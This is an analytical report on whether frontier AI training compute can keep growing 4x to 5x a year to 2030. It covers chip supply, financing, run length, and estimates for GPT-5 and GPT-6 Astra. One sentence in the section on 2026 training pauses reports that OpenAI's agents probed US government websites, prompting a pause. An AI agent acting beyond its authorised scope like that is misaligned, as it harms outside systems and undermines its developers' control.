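The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

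Training runs slightly longer than the limit lose little. By the same formula, a 12-month run achieves 94% of the best possible result, and a 17-month run achieves 74%. The limit depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. If hardware alone improved, the best length would be 40 months, so slower algorithmic progress would make longer runs worthwhile again.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tested the model on 95 past runs. Developers who weighed an early start against better hardware would train on recent chips, but the average run used a chip design about 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Researchers linked to EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware improves in jumps too unpredictable to plan around.

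The post concludes that the model describes developers' decisions badly but that most of its upper limits are plausible. The longest training run in the data lasted six months. Developers who want to release quickly would also choose a shorter run than the formula gives.

It is less clear how close developers are to the limit. A trend that reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 would have put frontier runs at nearly five months in September 2025. But *AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published that month, cites reports that they had stabilised at around two months. If those reports are right, runs may have stopped lengthening well before the limit, and developers would still have room to lengthen them. At 1.4x a year, runs would take more than four years to grow from two months to 8.6.

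Epoch AI's preview draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how fast training compute would grow if training runs stopped getting longer. For 19 frontier models with known training times, it calculates how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in one year. That amount grew 3.2x a year (interval 2.3x to 4.3x), while actual training compute grew 4.8x a year.

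The draft assumes that runs can lengthen to a full year, so it expects the slowdown in March 2029 instead of May 2027. If growth fell from 4.8x to 3.2x in March 2029, the largest run at the end of 2029 would have about 70% of the compute that the trend implies, compared with about a third if growth fell in May 2027.

The 3.2x rate is uncertain. Elsewhere, the draft says the computing power used to train frontier models grows about 2.4x a year. If training runs stay the same length, the two figures should match, though the interval is wide enough to include both.

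If training runs don't get longer, developers would have to increase computing power 4.8x a year to keep training compute growing at that rate. The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3x a year, so the remaining 1.45x a year would have to come from training across several sites or using a larger share of each one. According to the draft, developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters.

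The limit on how long training runs can last makes it harder for compute to keep growing at 4x to 5x a year. It does not reduce the estimate of what is feasible by 2030, because Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, already assumed runs of two to nine months.

### A growing share of the world's chips

If developers add chips to their training runs faster than the world's supply grows, they need an ever larger share of it. Three measures bear on how long that can last:

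| Measure | What it counts | Recent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Combined speed of the AI chips in existence | 2.6x |
| Sales | Combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x |
| Spending | What one developer pays for computing | Anthropic 4x, OpenAI 3x |

Epoch AI published these figures in October and November 2026. Growth in the stock has slowed. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put average growth at 3.3x a year since 2022, and the stock tripled in 2025. Sales growth slowed first, from about 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024.

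The stock follows sales with a delay because it includes the chips from earlier years. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since the total tripled that year, about 13 million of them were new. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add another 33 million:

(20 + 33) / 20 ≈ 2.7

This is close to the 2.6x that Epoch AI measured. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant. Any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

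In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five.

The more recent growth rate of 2.6x brings the limit closer. This table starts from a 20% share at the end of 2025 and keeps the laboratories' own growth at 4x:

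| Combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic | World total grows 3x a year | World total grows 2.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | March 2029 | February 2028 |
| 80% | October 2030 | March 2029 |
| 100% | August 2031 | September 2029 |

At the lower rate, two companies would use every AI chip in the world before 2030. That won't happen, so either their growth must slow or the world's supply of chips must grow faster. The starting share, which You put at 15% to 20%, makes little difference, since starting from 15% delays each date in the last column by eight months. Epoch's later estimates for the two companies add up to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 18% of the 16 million that You estimated were in operation at the end of 2025.

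The laboratories' own growth rate matters much more. If their compute grew only 3x a year against 2.6x for the world, they would need almost ten years to raise their share from 20% to 80%. The spending figures aren't enough to determine which rate is right. A dollar has historically bought about 1.3x more AI computing each year, so compute should grow faster than spending. But the price of an hour on a given chip rose by about 30% in 2026, which would have cancelled that gain.

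Anthropic has already gained share from a rival by agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Further gains would have to come from chips used elsewhere, such as by smaller AI developers or in the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. Those chips may be hard to free up. Meta, for example, uses a large part of its chips to recommend content, which is its core business.

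However, Epoch AI points out in *AI in 2030* that a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was running. The largest run can therefore grow faster than the total for some time. If its computing power grows 5x a year and the world's total grows 2.6x, the run will need 20% of the total by the end of 2028. At 4x a year, it will reach that share in mid-2030. OpenAI and Anthropic now use about 20% of the total for everything they do, so the largest run may not be able to keep growing faster than the total until the end of the decade.

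In You's view, progress is unlikely to stop at that point. The laboratories' compute would still grow, but no faster than the world's total. At present rates, it would grow 2.6x a year instead of 4x, so the gap between their compute and the old trend would widen by a factor of about 1.5 every year.

### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the laboratories can't take a larger share, they can keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry does. You estimates that this would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year. A simple calculation gives a steeper rate. If the stock of chips is to grow 4x a year indefinitely, each year's purchases must also grow 4x, and each dollar buys 1.3x more computing than the year before:

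4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1

AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. You takes roughly $1 trillion as the starting point for 2027. Growth of 3.1x a year would bring spending to $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, about a tenth of world output. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029. He concludes that growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

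Spending has been growing much more slowly than that. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. They were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and part of that pays for future leases and power contracts instead of chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

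The largest training run of 2030 may also cost more than the trend forecasts suggest. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the 10-gigawatt cluster in *AI in 2030* would cost $380 billion, compared with the report's figure of $200 billion. Cheaper or more efficient chips could lower the cost by 2030.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) answered the worry about money with a case study of Anthropic. The company had announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly that much in debt:

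- Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
- Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Google gives lenders partial protection if the tenant stops paying rent.

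Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, though they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

That conclusion is convincing for the next year or two, but less so for 2029. Broadcom and the two investment firms behind the chip deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require nearly $700 billion of debt. Most of the first loan also relies on guarantees from Broadcom, so if demand for AI fell, the company would lose sales just as lenders called on those guarantees.

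OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was high enough by mid-2026 to cover their computing costs, but not salaries and other expenses as well. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, while Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined computing bill was about $90 billion a year, counting OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 and Anthropic's third-quarter rate. To keep covering that bill, their revenue would have to grow as fast as the bill does, at 3x to 4x a year.

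Investors can also lose patience with one company while the industry booms. Axios reported in April, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

If capital spending stopped growing in 2026, the stock of chips would still expand. Extending the sales estimate above, with each year's money buying 1.3x as much computing as the previous year's, gives growth in the stock of 1.8x in 2027, 1.6x in 2028 and 1.5x in 2029. After three years the stock would be about four times larger, compared with 64 times larger if it grew 4x a year.

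### Longer waits between investments

Even investors with enough money may prefer to expand in stages and check the returns before committing more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each stage takes longer than the last, because larger investments require slower kinds of construction:

| Developer's investment in compute | What it requires | Time needed |
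|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

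The analysts estimate that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. When they wrote, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the accumulated delays, they expect it to reach that level around 2035, an average growth of about 1.5x a year.

The analysts acknowledge that companies can build faster. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take up to two years. The analysts expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's more recent list of data centres puts it in January 2028, so that forecast has also been too slow so far. Anthropic's loans are further evidence against the argument for a slowdown, because lenders committed money before they could see the returns.

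The argument also applies to a developer's total compute, not to its largest training run. The analysts thought training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if developers devoted a larger share of their total compute to training.

### Compute for users, experiments and reinforcement learning

A developer uses only a small part of its compute for its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

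Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public. Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving more compute for final training. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether final training's share of compute rises or falls as a developer catches up.

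Demand from users could divert compute from training. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But developers are also getting more out of each chip. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6x in a year while compute grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute could handle nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

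In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects developers to expand training and inference together, unless they can't get enough power in one place or have to pay more for it. A large training run needs a great deal of power at a few sites, while inference can be spread more widely, so developers would then use more of their new chips for inference.

A one-time cut in the share of a developer's compute that goes to its largest training run matters less than a change in the growth rate. If a developer's compute grows 4x a year and it halves that share, the largest run falls six months behind the trend and then grows 4x a year again. If the share instead fell by a quarter every year, the largest run would grow only 3x a year.

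Developers can also move compute the other way. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had used them all to train one model for 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the total would have been:

1.74e6 × 9.89e14 × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 5.9e27 FLOP

That is about 12 times the largest 2025 model in Clancy and Naugle's sample. No company would stop serving its customers to do this, but it shows how much larger a run could be without new chips.

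Reinforcement learning also makes growth in training compute harder to project. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. This usually follows pretraining, the initial training on existing data. Some reports suggest that developers could soon use as much compute for these later stages as for pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor.

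Compute for reinforcement learning still counts as training compute, so total training compute can keep rising while pretraining levels off. But outside analysts may find the total harder to estimate. For DeepSeek's R1 model, Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-written data led to trillions of generated tokens. An estimate based only on the size of the pretraining data would leave out the generated tokens, and growth in training compute would appear to slow more than it had.

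### The training pauses of 2026

The trend lines also leave out decisions to pause or delay training for safety reasons, which two leading developers made in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

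In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

Short pauses in training barely affect a projection to 2030. At growth of 5x a year, a two-week delay reduces the compute expected on a given date by about 6%, while a six-month delay reduces it by more than half. Developers might still catch up quickly after a six-month delay. Construction companies and chip makers keep working while training stops, so the next run can use the additional chips.

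A longer or industry-wide pause could have a more lasting effect if it made investors doubt they would earn their money back. A developer that pauses alone for long risks falling behind its rivals, which is a reason to expect unilateral pauses to be short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the speed of AI development. An agreement to do so could keep training compute below the trend for longer, even if chips and money were available.

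## Have models released since 2023 kept to the projections?

Up to July 2025, the largest known training runs kept pace with growth of 4x to 5x a year. No developer or research group appears to have published a training-compute figure for a leading 2026 model, so outsiders can't check the first milestone in the assessment reports, 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026. Two older forecasts show that errors can arise both in measuring a compute trend and in projecting it.

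### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. As a growth factor this is:

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5

OpenAI did not forecast how long such growth would last, and argued only that people should prepare for far more capable systems in case it continued. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

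Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put dates on that argument. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, they priced the trend at what Google charged to rent its AI chips. They assumed that the chips always ran at top speed, which keeps the costs low:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
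| May 2020 | $9.4 million | GPT-3, at the same prices: $1.65 million |
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | none given |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's US output |
| June 2026 | more than US annual output | none needed |

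Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

Training compute has fallen below the earlier trend, as predicted. The trendline reached about 8.6e25 FLOP at the end of 2021. Extended to March 2023, it gives 1.6e27 FLOP, nearly 80 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By July 2025, it was at about 1,000 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4.

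Their wider expectation has held up less well. They expected compute to keep growing but progress to depend more on better algorithms and new applications than on larger training runs. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Yet in the two years after GPT-4 came out, the compute used in the largest known training run grew more than twentyfold.

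Showing that one growth rate is unaffordable doesn't rule out a slower one. By the same test, if training compute grew 5x a year from a $500 million run in early 2026, and compute per dollar grew 1.35x a year, a single run would not cost as much as US annual output until about 2034.

The 3.4-month doubling time may also have overstated past growth. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet, an image-recognition model of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If AlphaGo Zero used the 6.5e20 FLOP that Epoch AI now lists, and AlexNet the roughly 5e17 that Lohn and Musser's figures imply, the increase was only about 1,250-fold, or 4.2x a year over five years instead of 12x.

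The lower estimate may leave out AlphaGo Zero's simulated games, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI made a mistake. But GPT-3 was an early sign that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was too short. GPT-3 used only twice the compute that OpenAI had attributed to AlphaGo Zero 31 months earlier, while that doubling time implied more than 500 times as much.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The present trend looks sound on Epoch AI's estimates for three of the largest models:

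| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Annual growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 22 | 5.0x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 24 | 3.9x |

Grok 4 came out five months after Grok 3 and used only about 9% more compute, so ending the measurement at Grok 3 gives the top of the 4x to 5x range and ending it at Grok 4 gives the bottom. Both endpoints are valid, but the record rises in jumps, so the measured rate is high just after a jump and falls until the next one.

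The same method would have been badly misleading at the end of 2024. The largest model in Clancy and Naugle's samples for 2023 and 2024 used 5e25 FLOP, which implies growth of only 1.6x a year from GPT-4. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that the trend had ended, but xAI released Grok 3 two months later.

The growth rate depends even more on the estimate of GPT-4's compute than on the choice of final model. Training compute grew 2.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 if GPT-4 used twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, and 5.3x a year if it used half as much.

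Both of the later models also come from one developer. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival companies. The largest runs kept to the projections, but for a while they did not produce the best models.

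### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining if it had followed the old pattern of a 100-fold increase with each GPT generation. But Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

Epoch's analysts are confident about which of the two models used more compute but don't give a FLOP total for either. They estimate that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expect that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less, although their worked example uses about $200 million. At Grok 4's ratio of compute to cost, $200 million to $500 million would buy 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP, or roughly 10 to 24 times GPT-4's training compute. This range is only a rough guide to GPT-4.5's compute, and it gives no lower limit for GPT-5's.

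The explanation lies in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive, so that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these techniques could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, the original budget is:

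$200 million + $2 million = $202 million

With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training needs much less pretraining beneath it:

$20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The tenfold saving is approximate, since the analysts had limited data and the effect varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or used the savings to post-train a smaller model for much longer. Epoch's analysts think OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training requires a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and specialised data that people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users,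 but the analysts are unsure how much that mattered.

The reduction in compute applied only to GPT-5's final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training compute can't grow faster than total training compute for long. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pretraining compute after eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning.

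### GPT-6 Astra

That prediction has probably come true. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the product of its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on that many GPUs.

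A GPU count alone doesn't give the total FLOP, and "largest" might refer to the hardware rather than the amount of computation. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no figure for training compute, model size or training time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count.

Enough information is public to make a rough estimate with the hardware method. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named the chips as Grace Blackwell NVL72. The article describes them as 100,000 server racks, but the count must refer to GPUs, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would need about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a combined speed of 2e22 FLOP/s for 3.7 million such GPUs.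 That is 5.4e15 FLOP/s each, which corresponds to 8-bit arithmetic. The Epoch AI article assumes 30% utilisation.

The length of the run is the weakest input. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion adds no independent evidence, because it multiplies the same number of days by an assumed rental price. LifeArchitect's unofficial tracker page, *GPT 6*, has pretraining lasting from about January to July 2026. For a 90-day run:

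100,000 × 5.4e15 × 0.30 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

Training at 16-bit precision would halve the result:

| Length of run | 16-bit training (FLOP) | 8-bit training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6.3e26 | 1.3e27 |
| 120 days | 8.4e26 | 1.7e27 |
| 180 days | 1.3e27 | 2.5e27 |

All six results are higher than the estimate for Grok 4 and the rough range for GPT-4.5. But they are based on OpenAI running exactly 100,000 GPUs throughout at 30% utilisation, and utilisation may have been different, particularly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios. Analysts could reasonably include or exclude the compute those models used.

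### The milestone for the end of 2026

The January 2025 Safety Report's milestone of 100 times GPT-4's compute is roughly 2e27 FLOP, or four times the estimate for Grok 4. Of the six combinations for Astra, only a six-month run at 8-bit precision exceeds the milestone. The others fall short by factors of 1.2 to 3.3.

Astra may not be the year's largest model either. No research group has published an estimate for rivals such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The milestone cannot be confirmed or rejected until a developer discloses more.

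Developers had the hardware for training runs much larger than GPT-4's. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) found that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that speed, a single run 100 times as large would take a little over four months. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice Fairwater's capacity by the end of 2026.

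OpenAI's next run could also pass the mark. Huang has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for the model after Astra, and four times Astra's compute would exceed 2e27 FLOP under every assumption in the table. Infobae reports no start date for that run.

A developer could reach 2e27 FLOP in 2026 even if training compute were growing more slowly than 4x to 5x a year. Growth of 3.4x a year from GPT-4, or 2.6x a year from Grok 4, would be enough. The estimates for Astra imply growth of 2.7x to 4.0x a year since GPT-4, so on these assumptions OpenAI's largest model reaches the lower end of the trend only at the highest estimate. A larger model from another company could change that result.

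### What missing figures do to the trend

Developers had been disclosing less for years, and the gap in public data widened in 2025. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data beyond early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose parameters developers keep private. In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

Leaving out models with undisclosed training compute makes growth look slower than it is. If Grok 4 had remained the largest model until September 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have fallen to about 2.5x a year, but that figure mostly reflects developers not disclosing their compute. A top-10 rule doesn't solve the problem, because when the largest models have no compute estimate, smaller ones take their places in the ranking and lower the trend line.

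Analysts can fill some of the gaps by inferring compute from test scores, but this may push the trend the other way. To find models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched Chinese leaderboards for models that scored higher than ones known to be just below that level. For image and video models, which have fewer standard benchmarks, it relied on other signs of quality, such as user preferences.

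Estimating training compute from benchmark scores works if higher scores usually mean more compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so an estimate based on those tasks would wrongly show GPT-5 as having used more. As training methods improve, estimates calibrated on older models will tend to be too high for newer ones. A trend fitted to these estimates would partly measure capability and could keep rising after training runs had stopped growing.

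A long-run average can also hide a recent change. Suppose training compute grew 5x a year for five years from 2020 and then only 2.5x a year for a year and a half. The average over the whole period would be 4.3x a year, still inside Epoch's published interval of 4x to 6x. So the current headline rate is good evidence about growth up to early 2025, but weak evidence about growth in 2026.

Model counts also depend on what developers disclose, because Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. It projected about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If it finds fewer, developers may have trained fewer large models than projected or disclosed less about them.

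The evidence from 2026 is much better for hardware and spending than for training runs. Between June and November, Epoch AI published new measurements of data-centre capacity, chip sales and what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute. These set an upper limit on the compute developers could have used for training, but they are a poor substitute for estimates of actual runs. For example, OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, but that year the company replaced GPT-4.5 with a model that took less compute to train.

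## How far apart are the forecasts on a common scale, and why?

Grok 4 is still the latest leading model with a published compute estimate, which makes it a convenient baseline. Multiplying its 5e26 FLOP by the three multiples that forecasters count from "today" gives between 6e28 and 1.5e30 FLOP for the largest run of 2030, a 24-fold range. The growth rates behind the forecasts differ much less, partly because nearly all of them come from Epoch AI. Much of the gap comes from differences in starting model and end date, which the forecasters didn't state.

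### The 2030 figures in FLOP

Only two of the totals below come from the sources themselves. Epoch AI gives 2e29 in its 2024 feasibility study, and Epoch AI gives 1e29 in *AI in 2030*. The other totals and all the growth rates are conversions, calculated from the stated multiples. The last column is the annual growth that would take compute from Grok 4 in July 2025 to each total, C, at the end of 2030, 5.5 years later:

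g = (C / 5e26)^(1/5.5)

| Source | Stated multiple | Assumed baseline | Resulting FLOP | Growth a year from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, summary box | 125x | Grok 4, 5e26 | 6e28 | 2.4x |
| The same | 125x | 1e26 | 1.3e28 | 1.8x |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 1,000x | Grok 4, 5e26 | 5e29 | 3.5x |
| The same | 1,000x | 1e26 | 1e29 | 2.6x |
| Bengio and colleagues, main text | 3,000x | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1.5e30 | 4.3x |
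| The same | 3,000x | 1e26 | 3e29 | 3.2x |
| Bengio and colleagues, supplement; Hobbs and colleagues | 10,000x | GPT-4, 2.1e25 | 2e29 | 3.0x |
| Epoch AI, feasibility study | 5,000x | Llama 3.1 405B, 4e25 | 2e29 | 3.0x |
| Pilz and colleagues, a 100-day run on their 2030 machine | none | none | 7e28 | 2.4x |

The first three multiples appear twice because their sources don't name a starting model. A starting point of 1e26 FLOP fits the thousandfold figure better, since multiplying it by 1,000 gives 1e29, which Epoch AI also states separately. Grok 4 fits the 3,000-fold figure better, because Bengio and colleagues count from the most compute-intensive models, and Grok 4 was the largest known when they published in February 2026. With these starting points, the two main trend forecasts are 1e29 and 1.5e30 FLOP, which differ by a factor of 15, although the multiples differ only by a factor of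 three.

Whether the forecasts imply a slowdown depends heavily on which end of 2030 they refer to. Most imply growth below 4x a year if they refer to December 2030. At 4x a year from GPT-4, compute would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level, or 2e29 FLOP, in November 2029. Reaching that total from Grok 4 requires growth of 3.8x a year by the first day of 2030, or 3.0x by December. For the earlier date, a thousandfold rise from Grok 4 requires 4.6x a year and a 3,000-fold rise requires 5.9x. A thousandfold rise could therefore mean that the trend continues or that it slows markedly, depending on the date. A 125-fold rise is below the trend on either date, at 2.9x a year for the start of 2030 or 2.4x for the end.

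### Changing one assumption at a time

A simple projection shows how much each choice matters. It starts from Grok 4 and grows 4x a year until the first day of 2030, 4.5 years later:

5e26 × 4^4.5 ≈ 2.6e29 FLOP

Each row of the next table changes one part of that projection and leaves the rest alone:

| What changes | From | To | Result (FLOP) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1e26 | 5e28 | 5 times lower |
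| Growth factor | 4x a year | 5x a year | 7e29 | 2.7 times higher |
| Number of years | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 | 1e30 | 4 times higher |
| Quantity measured | Largest run, 4x a year | Leading supercomputer, 2.5x a year | 3e28 | 8 times lower |
| Quantity measured | Largest run, 4x a year | Installed capacity, 2.3x a year | 2e28 | 12 times lower |
| Trend or feasibility | Trend | Middle estimate of what chip supply allows | 9e29 | 3.5 times higher |
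| Trend or feasibility | Trend | Low estimate of what power at one campus allows | 1e28 | 26 times lower |

The choice between 4x and 5x a year has the smallest effect, although Epoch AI has spent years narrowing down that rate.

Several of these choices usually differ at once, and their effects multiply. The 15-fold gap between the two main trend forecasts is easy to reproduce:

1e26 × 4^5 ≈ 1e29

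5e26 × 5^5 ≈ 1.6e30

The difference in baselines accounts for a factor of five, and five years of growth at 5x a year instead of 4x accounts for a factor of three. Epoch AI gives its growth rate as a range of 4x to 5x, so this is only one way to arrive at its total. But it suggests that the forecasts disagree more about how much compute leading models used in 2025 than about how fast it will grow.

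Differences can also partly cancel out. The 3,000-fold figure, counted from Grok 4, leads to a run about seven times larger than the 10,000-fold figure counted from GPT-4. Raising the growth rate from 4x to 5x over the 6.6 years from GPT-4 to November 2029 multiplies the total by 4.4. Continuing until mid-2030, five years after Grok 4, multiplies it by another 2.9. Switching the baseline then takes some of this back, because Grok 4 used only 57% of the compute that 5x annual growth from GPT-4 would imply:

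4.4 × 2.9 × 0.57 ≈ 7

Forecasts of different quantities can look further apart than they are. Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031, a rise of about 12-fold. The Safety Report's 3,000-fold rise concerns operations in one training run. To compare them, the gigawatts have to become computing speed. If chips do 42% more work per watt each year, the middle of EPRI's range, world computing speed grows about 70-fold in five years:

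12.3 × 1.42^5 ≈ 70

A factor of about 43 is still unexplained. If training runs stayed the same length, the largest would need 43 times its present share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI put that share at about 2.5% in 2025, so the run would need slightly more than all the AI chips in the world. A run twice as long would still need about half of them. The estimate is rough, but the two forecasts do conflict, and a difference in units explains only part of the gap.

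Epoch AI reached the best-known number, 2e29 FLOP, by extending the trend, and only then tested whether it was feasible. Its trend forecast and headline feasibility estimate are therefore the same number, and a report that gives both is repeating one calculation. The study's separate estimates for each resource differ from the trend; some are higher and some lower.

### Which figures share a source

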